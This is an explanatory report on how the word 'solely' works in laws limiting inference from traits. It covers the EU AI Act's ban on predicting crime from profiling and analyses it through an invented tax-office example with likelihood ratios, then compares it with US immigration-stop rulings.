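# The "solely" qualifier and evidential proximity in rules that restrict AI inference

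## What is the difference between inferring from conduct and inferring from traits?

A tax office can suspect someone of fraud because of their conduct or because of their traits. An official may notice that a taxpayer declared an income of €30,000 while the employer reported paying that person €45,000, or that the taxpayer comes from a region whose natives commit tax fraud more often than other people do. Both observations can be true, and both can raise the probability of fraud. But the income discrepancy concerns something this taxpayer did, whereas the regional fraud rate concerns a group the taxpayer belongs to and would apply equally to a neighbour from the same region who declared all their income.

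Some laws on artificial intelligence treat the two kinds of inference differently. For example, the European Union's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment based on objective and verifiable facts about the crime. Such a rule works only if someone can tell the two kinds of inference apart, which is much harder when a statistical model combines hundreds of inputs into one number than when an official has two separate documents to read.

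### Traits and conduct-linked facts

From here on, "trait" means a lasting feature of a person that is not itself an act, such as age, birthplace or ethnicity. A conduct-linked fact is a checkable fact tied to the particular act in question. If the question is tax fraud, the undeclared €15,000 is one. A speeding ticket is not, because it has nothing to do with the tax return, even though it records something the taxpayer did and anyone can verify it.

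Many facts about a person are neither conduct nor traits. The European Commission's *Recital 42*, the explanatory text behind the EU ban, lists nationality, place of birth, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. People choose their cars and run up their debts, so these are not traits in the way that a birthplace is. The legal term "characteristics" therefore covers more than "trait" does here.

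Facts also differ in how closely they connect to the conduct that someone infers from them. This report calls that closeness "evidential proximity", which is not an established legal term. A wage that the employer reported and the taxpayer left out is very closely connected to the suspected fraud. An expensive car bought in the same year is less closely connected, since there are many honest ways to pay for a car, and a birthplace is even less so.

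### Terms from anti-discrimination law

A protected characteristic is a trait that anti-discrimination law restricts as a ground for decisions. Acas, the British workplace advisory service, lists nine under the Equality Act 2010, including race, sex, age, disability and religion. Other traits, such as left-handedness, are not on the list. Birthplace is not listed by name either, though it often goes together with race.

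Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* (2010), this includes a characteristic the victim is wrongly thought to have. For example, an official who singles out a man for investigation in the mistaken belief that he is a Muslim directly discriminates against him, because the official's reason was religion.

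Indirect discrimination needs no such reason. The chapter of the Act headed *Discrimination* defines it as applying the same practice to everyone when that practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Suppose the tax office investigates every mismatch between declared and reported income, and employers in the trades where one ethnic group mostly works file careless wage reports. Honest members of that group will then face more investigations than other honest people, and the office will have to justify its practice. It cannot simply answer that it meant no harm. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) points out that the European Court of Human Rights does not require an intention to discriminate.

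The nearest American terms are "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact". Fisher Phillips' *New Executive Order Takes On Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of an employer that risks liability for disparate treatment by deciding to hire only women for a role. Disparate impact, the counterpart of indirect discrimination, has lost much of its federal support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. But Trump's order did not repeal any statute. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) notes that Title VII, the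 part of the Act on employment, itself makes disparate impact unlawful.

A proxy is a fact that stands in for a protected characteristic, and its use falls between the two kinds of discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose AI system has no data on skin colour but links one postcode with frequent loan defaults. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin, although the bank never considered it. This is only a working definition, since lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what connection a fact must have with a characteristic to count as its proxy. Some computer scientists use the word more loosely, for any input that helps to predict an outcome. The income mismatch would be a proxy for fraud in that looser sense, but not in the sense used here.

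### Profiling and learned models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their health, reliability, economic situation or behaviour. This is much wider than the everyday sense of the word, which suggests a police officer stopping people because of their race. Under the GDPR's definition, a program that compares declared with reported income and outputs a probability of fraud engages in profiling, even if it never receives a birthplace. Because profiling can draw on traits, conduct-linked facts or both, a rule against judging people solely by profiling is not quite the same as a rule against judging them solely by traits.

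Many profiling programs produce a score. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, describes scoring as a statistical method for predicting the probability of future behaviour, such as repaying a loan. A tax office uses the same arithmetic to estimate whether something has already happened.

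In a learned model, the program works out the scoring rule from past cases, and nobody writes it by hand. The office collects these cases, each with a set of inputs (income, age, region of birth, whether there was a mismatch) and a label recording whether investigators found fraud. In one of the simplest kinds of model, the program multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the probabilities are poor. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the probabilities come closer to the recorded labels. The program then applies the finished weights to new taxpayers. A neural network does the same through many layers of intermediate sums, so a weight need not belong to any one input.

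This procedure treats traits and conduct-linked facts the same way. Birthplace and mismatch are both columns of numbers, and training tends to give some weight to any column that reduces the errors beyond what the other columns already achieve. To keep a trait from influencing the scores, someone has to change the data, the training or the finished model.

The model also predicts a label, which is only what somebody once recorded. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The people who made the earlier selections had apparently done the same, so sex and background did help predict whom they had admitted. A tax model fitted to past findings of fraud will likewise reflect whom the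 investigators chose to investigate.

### Two uses of "solely"

The word "solely" has two different uses in European law, which are easy to confuse because both appear near the word "profiling". In the AI Act's ban, it describes which facts about a person a prediction is based on. In Article 22 of the GDPR, it describes how a decision is made. That article gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The test is whether a human took a real part in the decision. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

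A decision can be based solely on a trait without being made solely by a machine, and vice versa. A clerk who opens a file by hand on everyone from a certain region judges solely by a trait. A computer that sends a penalty notice whenever the income on a tax return is lower than the employer reported decides without human involvement, but it uses no trait. Adding a human reviewer would change the second case but not the grounds of the first, because a reviewer who looks only at birthplace has as little evidence as a machine that does the same.

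Courts and legislators have considered how much human involvement is enough to keep a decision from counting as solely automated. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 does not apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if banks give it a determining role in granting credit, even though a bank formally stands between the score and the customer.

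Britain has replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B restricts decisions that rest "entirely or partly" on especially sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, when the decision is also "based solely on automated processing". The first phrase is about the grounds for the decision and the second is about the process, so the restriction can apply when sensitive data is only part of the grounds, but not when a human was meaningfully involved.

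From here on, "solely" refers to grounds unless the text mentions automation.

### An invented tax office

Suppose a tax office has 10,000 taxpayers, half from one region (group A) and half from another (group B). In group A, 100 people have committed fraud, and in group B, 200 have. The office also compares each declared income with the employer's report. It finds a mismatch for 60% of those who committed fraud and for 3% of honest taxpayers, who may have made a mistake or have an employer who did. For simplicity, these percentages are the same in both groups.

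| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Committed fraud | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 4,800 | 9,700 |
| Committed fraud, with a mismatch | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Honest, with a mismatch | 147 | 144 | 291 |

The usual measure of how strongly each fact points to fraud is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. LessWrong's *Likelihood ratio* illustrates it with a murder by poison. If Professor Plum would have used poison with 25% probability and Mrs. White with 5%, the poison supports the case against Plum five times as strongly as the case against White. Scholars have applied the same mathematics to real trials since at least 1970, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes.

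For the mismatch, the calculation takes one line:

60% ÷ 3% = 20

For membership of group B, the office needs the share of group B among people who committed fraud and its share among honest people:

(200 ÷ 300) ÷ (4,800 ÷ 9,700) ≈ 66.7% ÷ 49.5% ≈ 1.35

A ratio of 1 would mean that the fact has no bearing on fraud. Membership of group B, with a ratio of 1.35, is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and the mismatch is strong evidence. Membership of group A has a ratio of about 0.66, which counts slightly in a taxpayer's favour. Fraud is still twice as common in group B as in group A, so a model trained on complete and accurate records of these taxpayers would normally give group membership some weight unless someone prevented it.

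The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence, not its evidential proximity. Here the closer fact also happens to be the stronger one. In another country, one region might have so much more fraud than the rest that birthplace also reached a ratio of 20, but birthplace would still be no closer to the person's conduct.

The office converts a ratio into a probability by multiplying the odds of fraud by that ratio. Before it knows anything about a particular taxpayer, the odds are 300 to 9,700, a probability of 3%. A mismatch multiplies the odds by 20, to 6,000 to 9,700, a probability of about 38%. Membership of group B, taken alone, raises the probability from 3% to 4%.

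The office investigates anyone whose probability of fraud is at least 35%. It would investigate nobody if it considered only birthplace. If it considered only the mismatch, it would investigate all 471 taxpayers who have one, including 291 who are honest.

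## What does "solely" mean in the EU ban on predicting crime from profiles?

The EU ban on crime prediction, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. It is a sole-basis rule, so someone breaks it only if the forbidden ground is the whole basis of the inference. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the ban in about a dozen pages of commentary and examples. The Guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission calls its examples "merely indicative", but regulators and companies have no fuller official account to work from.

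### The wording of the ban

According to the European Commission, the ban applies only when three conditions are met. First, someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service for the banned purpose or use it, so the ban binds both a software company and the police force that buys the software. Second, the system must assess or predict the risk that a natural person (a human being, not a company) will commit a criminal offence. Third, the assessment must be based solely on profiling the person, on assessing their "personality traits and characteristics", or on both.

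The ban's final clause exempts a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people in the EU should "always be judged on their actual behaviour" and not on characteristics such as birthplace, place of residence, number of children, debt or type of car. The principle of judging people on their behaviour is broader than the ban. If police weigh a man's birthplace together with a witness statement, they are judging him on more than his behaviour, but Article 5(1)(d) does not stop them because they are not relying solely on his birthplace.

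The Act takes its definition of "profiling" from the GDPR, which does not require any use of traits. Read literally, the ban could therefore cover a system that uses only conduct-linked facts. The European Commission reads the ban more narrowly. One of its examples of a permitted system carries out "profiling and categorisation of actual behaviour" in a crowd. The Commission explains that this assessment is not based solely on profiling, because it rests on verifiable facts about what the person did. In effect, "profiling" in the ban means profiling from something other than conduct, which fits Recital 42 but is narrower than the GDPR definition.

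The Commission also includes group profiling, which means building a profile of a group, such as terrorists, from past cases and then applying it to a new person. Training a model on past cases and using it to score new people is much the same, so a tax office cannot escape the ban by arguing that its model describes fraudsters in general rather than any particular taxpayer.

### How much else must an assessment rest on?

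If any extra input took a system outside the ban, a vendor could evade the ban by adding one trivial column of data. The European Commission therefore requires the other elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful". It gives no percentage or other measure and leaves the matter to case-by-case assessment. It does suggest verifiable facts established beforehand may be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that vendors and users will have to document their decisions so they can justify them later.

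The income mismatch in the invented tax office, with its likelihood ratio of 20, would easily pass this test. Suppose the office is looking for criminal fraud, and its model uses the mismatch and the region of birth together. The results for taxpayers with a mismatch are as follows.

| Taxpayers with a mismatch | Committed fraud | Honest | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 147 | 29% |
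| Group B | 120 | 144 | 45% |

With its threshold of 35%, the office opens files on all 264 members of group B with a mismatch and on none of the 207 members of group A with one. It treats taxpayers with the same mismatch differently because of where they were born. But birthplace is not the sole basis of anyone's score, so the ban in Article 5(1)(d) does not apply, though anti-discrimination law might still forbid the practice.

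The case is less clear for taxpayers without a mismatch. Among them, 80 of the 4,736 in group B committed fraud (about 1.7%), compared with 40 of the 4,793 in group A (about 0.8%). If the office had staff to spare and investigated those with the highest scores, it would choose people from group B. The system as a whole would still use a conduct-linked fact. But the lack of a mismatch would count in favour of everyone the office chose this way, and only their birthplace would distinguish them from the people it didn't investigate.

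Whether the ban covers those investigations depends on whether "solely" applies to each assessment or to the system as a whole. In the article, "based solely on" describes the risk assessments, and the European Commission writes that the ban aims to protect every individual whose risk of offending is predicted. Both points favour testing each assessment separately, but the Commission's examples all describe whole systems, so the question is open.

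### Evidence that exists before the prediction

The exclusion at the end of the ban applies only if a human is assessing whether someone was involved in a crime, and that assessment already rests on verifiable facts before the AI system supports it. The European Commission mainly has in mind cases where there is already a reasonable suspicion. In its clearest example, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery, partly because the two had taken part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. An AI system that was not used to find the suspects then combines number-plate records of their vehicles with predictions about places.

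The tax office could not rely on this exclusion, because it runs 10,000 returns through a program before any official has assessed anyone, and the program itself finds the mismatches. The office would have to fall back on the more general argument that its assessments are not based solely on profiling. An inspector who compared a taxpayer's two income figures before asking the system for help would be in a safer position.

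Police systems that qualify for the exclusion still count as "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that it permits but regulates. Their human overseers must have the competence, training and authority to question the results and stop using the system. On oversight, the European Commission draws on a 2022 EU judgment about air passenger data, which requires human reviewers to apply objective criteria. But neither the Act nor the Guidelines define "objective and verifiable facts", as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so readers have to infer what the phrase covers from the examples.

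### Are the Commission's examples consistent?

The European Commission describes some systems that the ban covers and some that it does not. Six of them are enough to test whether the Commission distinguishes between the two consistently.

| Purpose of the system | What it uses | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting terrorism | Age, nationality, address, type of car, marital status | Presumably banned |
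| Finding possible tax crimes | Double nationality, place of birth, number of children, opaque variables | Normally banned |
| Predicting violent and property offences by children | Relationships, and the risk levels of relatives and friends | Likely banned |
| Finding people who are preparing a crime in a crowd | Suspicious, dangerous behaviour | Not banned |
| Advising on a prisoner's early release | Past offences, behaviour relevant to rehabilitation, a personality profile | Not banned |
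| Advising a judge on pre-trial detention | Criminal histories in similar cases, age group, social behaviour, income, employment | Not banned |

The first two cases are easy because none of the named inputs concerns anything the person did. The "opaque variables" in the tax example are mostly inferred information, which the Commission considers predictive and therefore neither objective nor easy to verify. So a tax office could not take a model based on birthplace outside the ban by adding, for example, an "honesty score" bought from a data broker.

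The system for children has the same defect. Anyone can check who a child's brother is, but the brother's risk level is itself a prediction, and the child did nothing to cause it. In the example, police nevertheless register the children, subject them to extra inspections and refer them to youth care.

The pre-trial tool is harder to explain. Age group and income are much the same kind of information as the level of debt that Recital 42 lists, and the tool relies on records of other people in similar cases. Judged by its inputs alone, it is closer to the terrorism system than to the armed robbery investigation. It differs from the terrorism system because the defendant is already accused of a serious crime and the judge has to decide on detention anyway. The Commission seems to consider what evidence the authorities had before they ran the tool, and most of its examples are consistent with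 that principle.

The weakness of this principle is that the evidence against the defendant concerns the crime charged, whereas the tool predicts a different crime or an escape. A video of a man robbing a shop in March has close evidential proximity to that robbery, but it is much weaker evidence of whether he will rob another shop in June. His arrest also doesn't bring an input such as his income any closer to a June robbery. As the Commission applies it, the exclusion requires a link between the evidence and the old crime, but not between the tool's inputs and the new one. This is also a loose reading of the text, since a human assessment of "involvement" in a criminal activity describes an investigation better than a hearing about detention or early release.

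Two other examples fit the Commission's explanations poorly. In the crowd example, the system first classifies someone's behaviour and a human reviews the result before anyone acts, but the exclusion requires a human assessment that already rests on facts. This system would fit better under the general test of what "solely" means. In the tax example, taxpayers have already filed their returns, so any fraud in them is in the past, but the Commission says the ban in principle concerns future offences and those that may be under way. Recital 42 refers to predicting an "actual or potential criminal offence", which supports the example more than the Commission's general statement.

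### Is a criminal record a trait or a fact about conduct?

A conviction records an act, and officials can verify it, so it is not a trait in the sense used here. But it is a conduct-linked fact only about the old crime, and is not tied to any other offence the person may have committed or may commit in future.

Article 5(1)(d) does not mention criminal records, and the European Commission treats them in different ways. In its customs example, a system that assesses the risk that imported goods are illegal may consider the importer's record for drug trafficking. The Commission counts this "prior involvement in criminal activity" as part of the objective and verifiable information that keeps the system outside the ban. In the early-release example, past offences are also among the facts that the human assesses, and the profile only supports that assessment. But in the pre-trial example, criminal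 history appears next to age group and income in the tool's data. And when the Commission describes the high-risk systems that the ban permits, it lists "past criminal behaviour" with profiling and personality traits, which suggests that a record, like a profile, is not enough on its own to base a prediction on.

The article requires facts directly linked to "a criminal activity", but the Commission's paraphrase has "that activity", meaning the one in which the authorities suspect the person's involvement. If a link to any criminal activity is enough, police could start from someone's ten-year-old burglary conviction and let a system predict from age and address whether that person will commit another burglary. The old conviction would not be enough if the facts must concern the suspected crime.

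The stricter reading fits the purpose of the ban better, since otherwise everyone with a criminal record might lose the ban's protection for life. But it is hard to reconcile with the early-release example, where nobody suspects the prisoner of a new crime. Perhaps the most workable reading is that a record counts as a fact when authorities decide how to deal with the offence it records, for instance whether to shorten the sentence. When they are looking for suspects in a new crime, the same record works much more like a profile. The customs example permits more than this reading would, although the system there also has facts about the goods.

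### Predictions that the ban does not cover

Police may use AI to predict where crime will happen, since this does not normally assess any particular person. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime so that police can plan their patrols. The exemption ends when the area's score becomes part of a resident's profile. A tax office could use regional fraud rates to decide where to station its inspectors, but if it added the regional rate to each resident's score, it would be assessing individuals.

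The ban covers only natural persons, so it does not apply to companies. A tax authority may use AI to assess the risk that a company has committed fraud. However, a self-employed lawyer or sole trader can count as a natural person.

The exemption for administrative offences matters more to the tax office. The European Commission considers their prosecution less intrusive and places checks for "irregularities in tax" outside the ban, even if they might also turn up information about crimes. An office looking only for unpaid tax and civil penalties could therefore select returns by birthplace alone without breaking Article 5(1)(d). It might still break anti-discrimination law or the Act's separate ban on social scoring, which the Commission also applies to its tax example. A government can't escape the ban just by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, because "criminal offence"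 has its own meaning in EU law and the Court of Justice can review the national label.

Private businesses may profile customers to protect their own interests if crime is only incidental to the profiling. For example, the ban does not cover a bank that looks for irregular payments to avoid losses, but it can cover one that screens customers for money laundering because the law requires it to. The Commission regards that screening as lawful under the ban if the bank uses only the data that the money-laundering legislation specifies and a human verifies the predictions.

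The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission has not explained where law enforcement ends and national security begins. A system supplied for both purposes must comply with the Act.

### How "solely" got into the ban, and whether it should be there

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 classified individual risk assessments by police as high-risk but did not ban crime prediction. A year later, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill argued in a report that predictive policing violates human dignity, according to Computer Weekly. The Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 contained a ban without the word "solely". That ban covered administrative as well as criminal offences and included a person's location and past criminal behaviour among the forbidden grounds.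 Negotiations with the member states' governments produced the narrower wording, and by February 2024 the agreed text of the recital included "solely". Lawmakers also removed past criminal behaviour from the forbidden grounds, which is some evidence that they did not want to treat a criminal record the same way as a place of birth, though they kept the phrase "past criminal behaviour" in the Act's list of high-risk uses.

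One argument for a narrow ban is that crime prediction can be useful. The European Commission believes it can help authorities with scarce resources work more efficiently and act before a crime happens. It cites OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service adopted to predict reoffending. But the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch justice ministry later told the probation service to adjust the tool or stop using it, after an investigation found that it had estimated the risk wrongly in a quarter of cases.

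A better argument is that authorities have to make some of these predictions anyway. A judge who decides on pre-trial detention must estimate whether the accused will flee or commit another crime. An EU directive requires an assessment of the danger of reoffending for people convicted of child sexual abuse. If lawmakers banned every AI tool that gives weight to a personal characteristic, judges would still have to predict, but without those tools. That might be better or worse, depending on how well judges and the tools perform.

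The opposite view is that "solely" leaves the ban with little effect, because almost any real police database contains something besides traits. A vendor can therefore keep using traits and stay outside the ban. Computer Weekly also considers the ban only partial, but because it omits predictions about places.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a much wider prohibition. It would cover predictive, profiling and risk assessment systems in law enforcement, social security and migration, "regardless of human involvement in the final decision". It would include systems with rules written by hand, and would apply to both past and future suspected offences. Unlike the AI Act, Amnesty describes its target as decisions based "primarily" on group probabilities and not on individual behaviour. Under that wording, a system that otherwise relied on traits would not automatically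 be exempt because it used one substantial fact.

Amnesty objects to relying on human review because an official sees the file only after the system has singled the person out for scrutiny that others escape. If officials check one group more often, they find more violations in that group, and those findings can become training data for the next model. Officials also tend to trust automated recommendations too much.

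Yet Amnesty International accepts the check that the invented tax office makes. It considers a discrepancy between the employer's figure and the taxpayer's a legitimate reason to correct a return or ask for more documents. It adds that if a rule based on such discrepancies flags marginalised groups disproportionately, the authority must test the rule for indirect discrimination.

Amnesty's distinction is harder to apply once a model is involved. An inspector who sees a €15,000 difference and asks for an explanation is acting on a fact about that taxpayer. A model that converts the same difference into a 38% probability of fraud relies on other people's records, and Amnesty rejects that kind of calculation. Presumably Amnesty would accept the inspector's check and oppose the score, even though an office that considered only the difference would select the same 471 people either way.

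The tax office's figures support Amnesty's criticism of "solely" more than they support its whole proposal. The EU rule allows birthplace to determine which taxpayers with a mismatch are investigated. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to restrict the use of birthplace even when it is combined with other facts, but they would not necessarily have to ban a score based only on the mismatch.

### Enforcement and amendments

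The Act sets its highest fines for the practices it bans, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these figures for the newest ban. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(d), and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on what "solely" means there.

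The first substantive amendment to the Act, made in July 2026, left the ban on crime prediction unchanged. That amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The amendment did postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months, moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, a police force whose system combines traits with one substantial fact is subject neither to the ban nor to the Act's high-risk duties, such as those on human oversight and data quality. Data-protection law and criminal procedure still apply.

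Adding a human reviewer will not exempt a police force from the high-risk duties once they begin. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system by what its provider intends it to do, which human involvement does not change. Under Article 5(1)(d), by contrast, a human assessment already based on facts can make an otherwise banned use permissible. Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission must consider each year whether the list of bans needs amending and share its findings with lawmakers.

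## How do other rules treat a trait that is one factor among several?

The EU ban on crime prediction does not apply when an assessment has a substantial basis besides traits. Other laws are stricter. A decisive-factor rule forbids letting a trait change the result, even when the decision also has other grounds, and an any-factor rule forbids giving the trait any weight at all. Legislators and judges seldom use these labels, and often a single word, such as "solely" or "motivating", determines which kind of rule they have made.

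### The three rules in the tax office

In the invented tax office, a mismatch between declared and reported income indicates a 29% probability of fraud in group A and 45% in group B, because fraud is twice as common in group B. The office's threshold of 35% falls between the two, so all 264 people it investigates belong to group B. Birthplace alone would not have led to any of these investigations, since members of group B without a mismatch fall far below the threshold. But among people with a mismatch, birthplace determines who is investigated. The office therefore breaks a decisive-factor rule but not a sole-basis rule.

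With a different threshold or different inputs, the answer changes.

| Method | Whom the office investigates | Sole-basis rule | Decisive-factor rule | Any-factor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace only, threshold 3% | All 5,000 in group B | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Mismatch and birthplace, threshold 35% | 264 with a mismatch, all in group B | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Mismatch and birthplace, threshold 25% | All 471 with a mismatch | Kept | Kept | Broken |
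| Mismatch only, threshold 35% | All 471 with a mismatch | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The last two methods select the same people, yet an any-factor rule forbids one of them. Birthplace doesn't change who is selected at the current 25% threshold, but it would begin to decide cases if a staff shortage led the office to raise the threshold to 35%, even without any change to the model.

"Changing the result" is also ambiguous. Take an honest member of group B who has a mismatch because her employer made a mistake. If she had been born in the other region, the office would not have investigated her. But if the office had ignored everyone's birthplace, her probability of fraud would have been 38%, and it would still have investigated her. By the second comparison, using birthplace did not change her result and only spared the 207 members of group A who also had a mismatch.

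Anti-discrimination law mostly uses the first comparison, because it asks whether someone was worse off than a person without the trait. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employees dismissed for being gay or transgender, the US Supreme Court asked whether "changing the employee's sex would have yielded a different choice". Birthplace is decisive for all 264 by that test.

### Immigration stops in the United States

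One evening in March 1973, two Border Patrol officers parked beside a motorway in southern California and watched passing cars in their headlights. They chased and stopped one, and later said their only reason was that its three occupants looked Mexican. The two passengers were in the country illegally, and a jury convicted the driver of transporting them. *Whose Common Sense?* (Chacón, 2025) describes the driver as a US citizen from Puerto Rico.

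In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that stopping a car only because its occupants appeared to be of Mexican ancestry violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Away from the border itself, officers on patrol need "specific articulable facts" that make it reasonable to suspect that a car contains people who are in the country illegally. This is a sole-basis rule for ethnicity, so officers may still consider it alongside other facts. As García Hernández recounts in *Justice Brett Kavanaugh and racial proxies*, the Court called Mexican appearance "a relevant factor", reasoning that a person of Mexican ancestry was likely enough to be a foreigner.

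How much such a rule restrains officers depends on what other factors they must add. The other factors the Court allowed included closeness to the border, style of dress and haircut. Chacón objects that these require nothing beyond racial profiling and can amount to a judgment about racial appearance. If an officer thinks a man looks Mexican partly because of his haircut, the haircut is hardly a second piece of evidence. The European Commission tries to prevent a similar problem by requiring "real, substantial and meaningful" additional elements, but *Brignoni-Ponce* has no equivalent phrase. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later decided that Hispanic appearance could no longer count towards suspicion in southern California because so many people there are Hispanic.

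The question arose again in June 2025, when federal agents began immigration raids across Los Angeles. On 11 July, District Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong temporarily barred them from stopping people based solely on four factors, alone or in combination: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, presence at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and the type of work a person appeared to do.

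Frimpong's order was still a sole-basis rule, since an agent could give weight to ethnicity once he had a fact outside the order's list. But it was much stronger than a rule about ethnicity alone. Under *Brignoni-Ponce*, an agent who saw a Latino man at a car wash could argue that the car wash was a second reason to stop him, which the order did not allow. Lawmakers can close much of the gap in a sole-basis rule by naming the weak facts that usually accompany the trait and forbidding decisions based only on the trait and those facts.

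In *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025), the US Supreme Court suspended the order on 8 September in four unsigned sentences that gave no reasons. Writing only for himself, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote by saying that apparent ethnicity "alone cannot furnish reasonable suspicion" but can be relevant together with other salient factors. In his view, those included the large number of people living illegally in the area, the places where they look for work, the jobs they often do, and the fact that many speak little English. All but the first overlap with the judge's list, so he was willing to accept as sufficient much the same combination that she had found insufficient.

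Kavanaugh also doubted that the plaintiffs were entitled to a court order about future stops, partly because agents use a variety of factors and "might not rely only on those factors" if they stopped the plaintiffs again. Sole-basis rules therefore have the awkward consequence that, to get an injunction, people must show that officials will probably consider their ethnicity again and nothing else of substance.

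In her dissent, joined by two other justices, Sonia Sotomayor relied on earlier cases in which the Court refused to find reasonable suspicion based on facts that describe "a very large category of presumably innocent" people. About 47% of the district's residents are Latino. Kavanaugh wrote that about 10% of the people in the area, or 2 million out of 20 million, are there illegally. Sotomayor criticised the government for asserting that figure without a citation.

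Those two percentages are enough for a rough calculation. If all 2 million people living there illegally were Latino, they would make up 21% of the 9.4 million Latino residents. The likelihood ratio of being Latino would be about 2.4, compared with 20 for the tax office's mismatch. The true ratio is lower, because some of the people living there illegally are not Latino. Chacón notes that about a third of the unauthorised population nationwide comes from Asia, Europe and Africa.

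Kavanaugh was defending the combination of factors, which may be stronger evidence than ethnicity alone. But he did not estimate how much stronger, and the other factors may add less than they appear to. García Hernández points out that 55% of Los Angeles County residents aged five and over speak a language other than English at home, and 58% of those also speak English at least "very well". An agent who overhears a conversation in Spanish therefore learns little about whether the speaker knows English, let alone whether he is in the country legally.

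A solo opinion attached to an emergency order does not bind other courts. The legal scholar Duncan Hosie reports in *Factual Revisionism* that federal officials nevertheless began treating Kavanaugh's opinion as a binding rule, and he accuses Kavanaugh of replacing the trial court's findings with uncited claims of his own. In February 2026, according to Mealey's *Government's Portrayal Of High Court Ruling In LA Patrols Case Is 'False'* (2026), Frimpong called the government's portrayal of the Supreme Court's decision "false" and let most of the lawsuit continue.

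In a footnote to *Trump v. Illinois*, decided in December 2025, Kavanaugh wrote that officers must not make "interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity", which seemed to contradict his earlier opinion. Epps (2025), in *More thoughts on Justice Kavanaugh's views on race*, considers whether the word "interior" reconciles the two, since *Brignoni-Ponce* was about stops near the border, but he remains puzzled. Los Angeles, the setting of the earlier case, is about 134 miles from the main crossing into Mexico, while Chicago, the setting of the later one, is within 100 miles of an external boundary, which immigration officials count as a reasonable distance.

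The opinions can also be reconciled if "based on" is ambiguous, since it may mean based entirely, decisively, or to any degree. If Kavanaugh meant "entirely," the footnote repeats what he had already written. If he meant "to any degree," it would replace the *Brignoni-Ponce* rule away from the border. Drafters who leave out an adverb such as "solely" may therefore leave a court to choose the meaning rather than make the rule stricter.

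Frimpong issued her *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* on 23 October 2026. She found that the plaintiffs could probably prove a policy of stopping people just because they look Latino, or Latino and working class, but did not make a final finding that such a policy exists. The order relies on the Fourth Amendment, which requires suspicion specific to the person, and on the Fifth, under which agents cannot choose whom to stop "just based upon their race".

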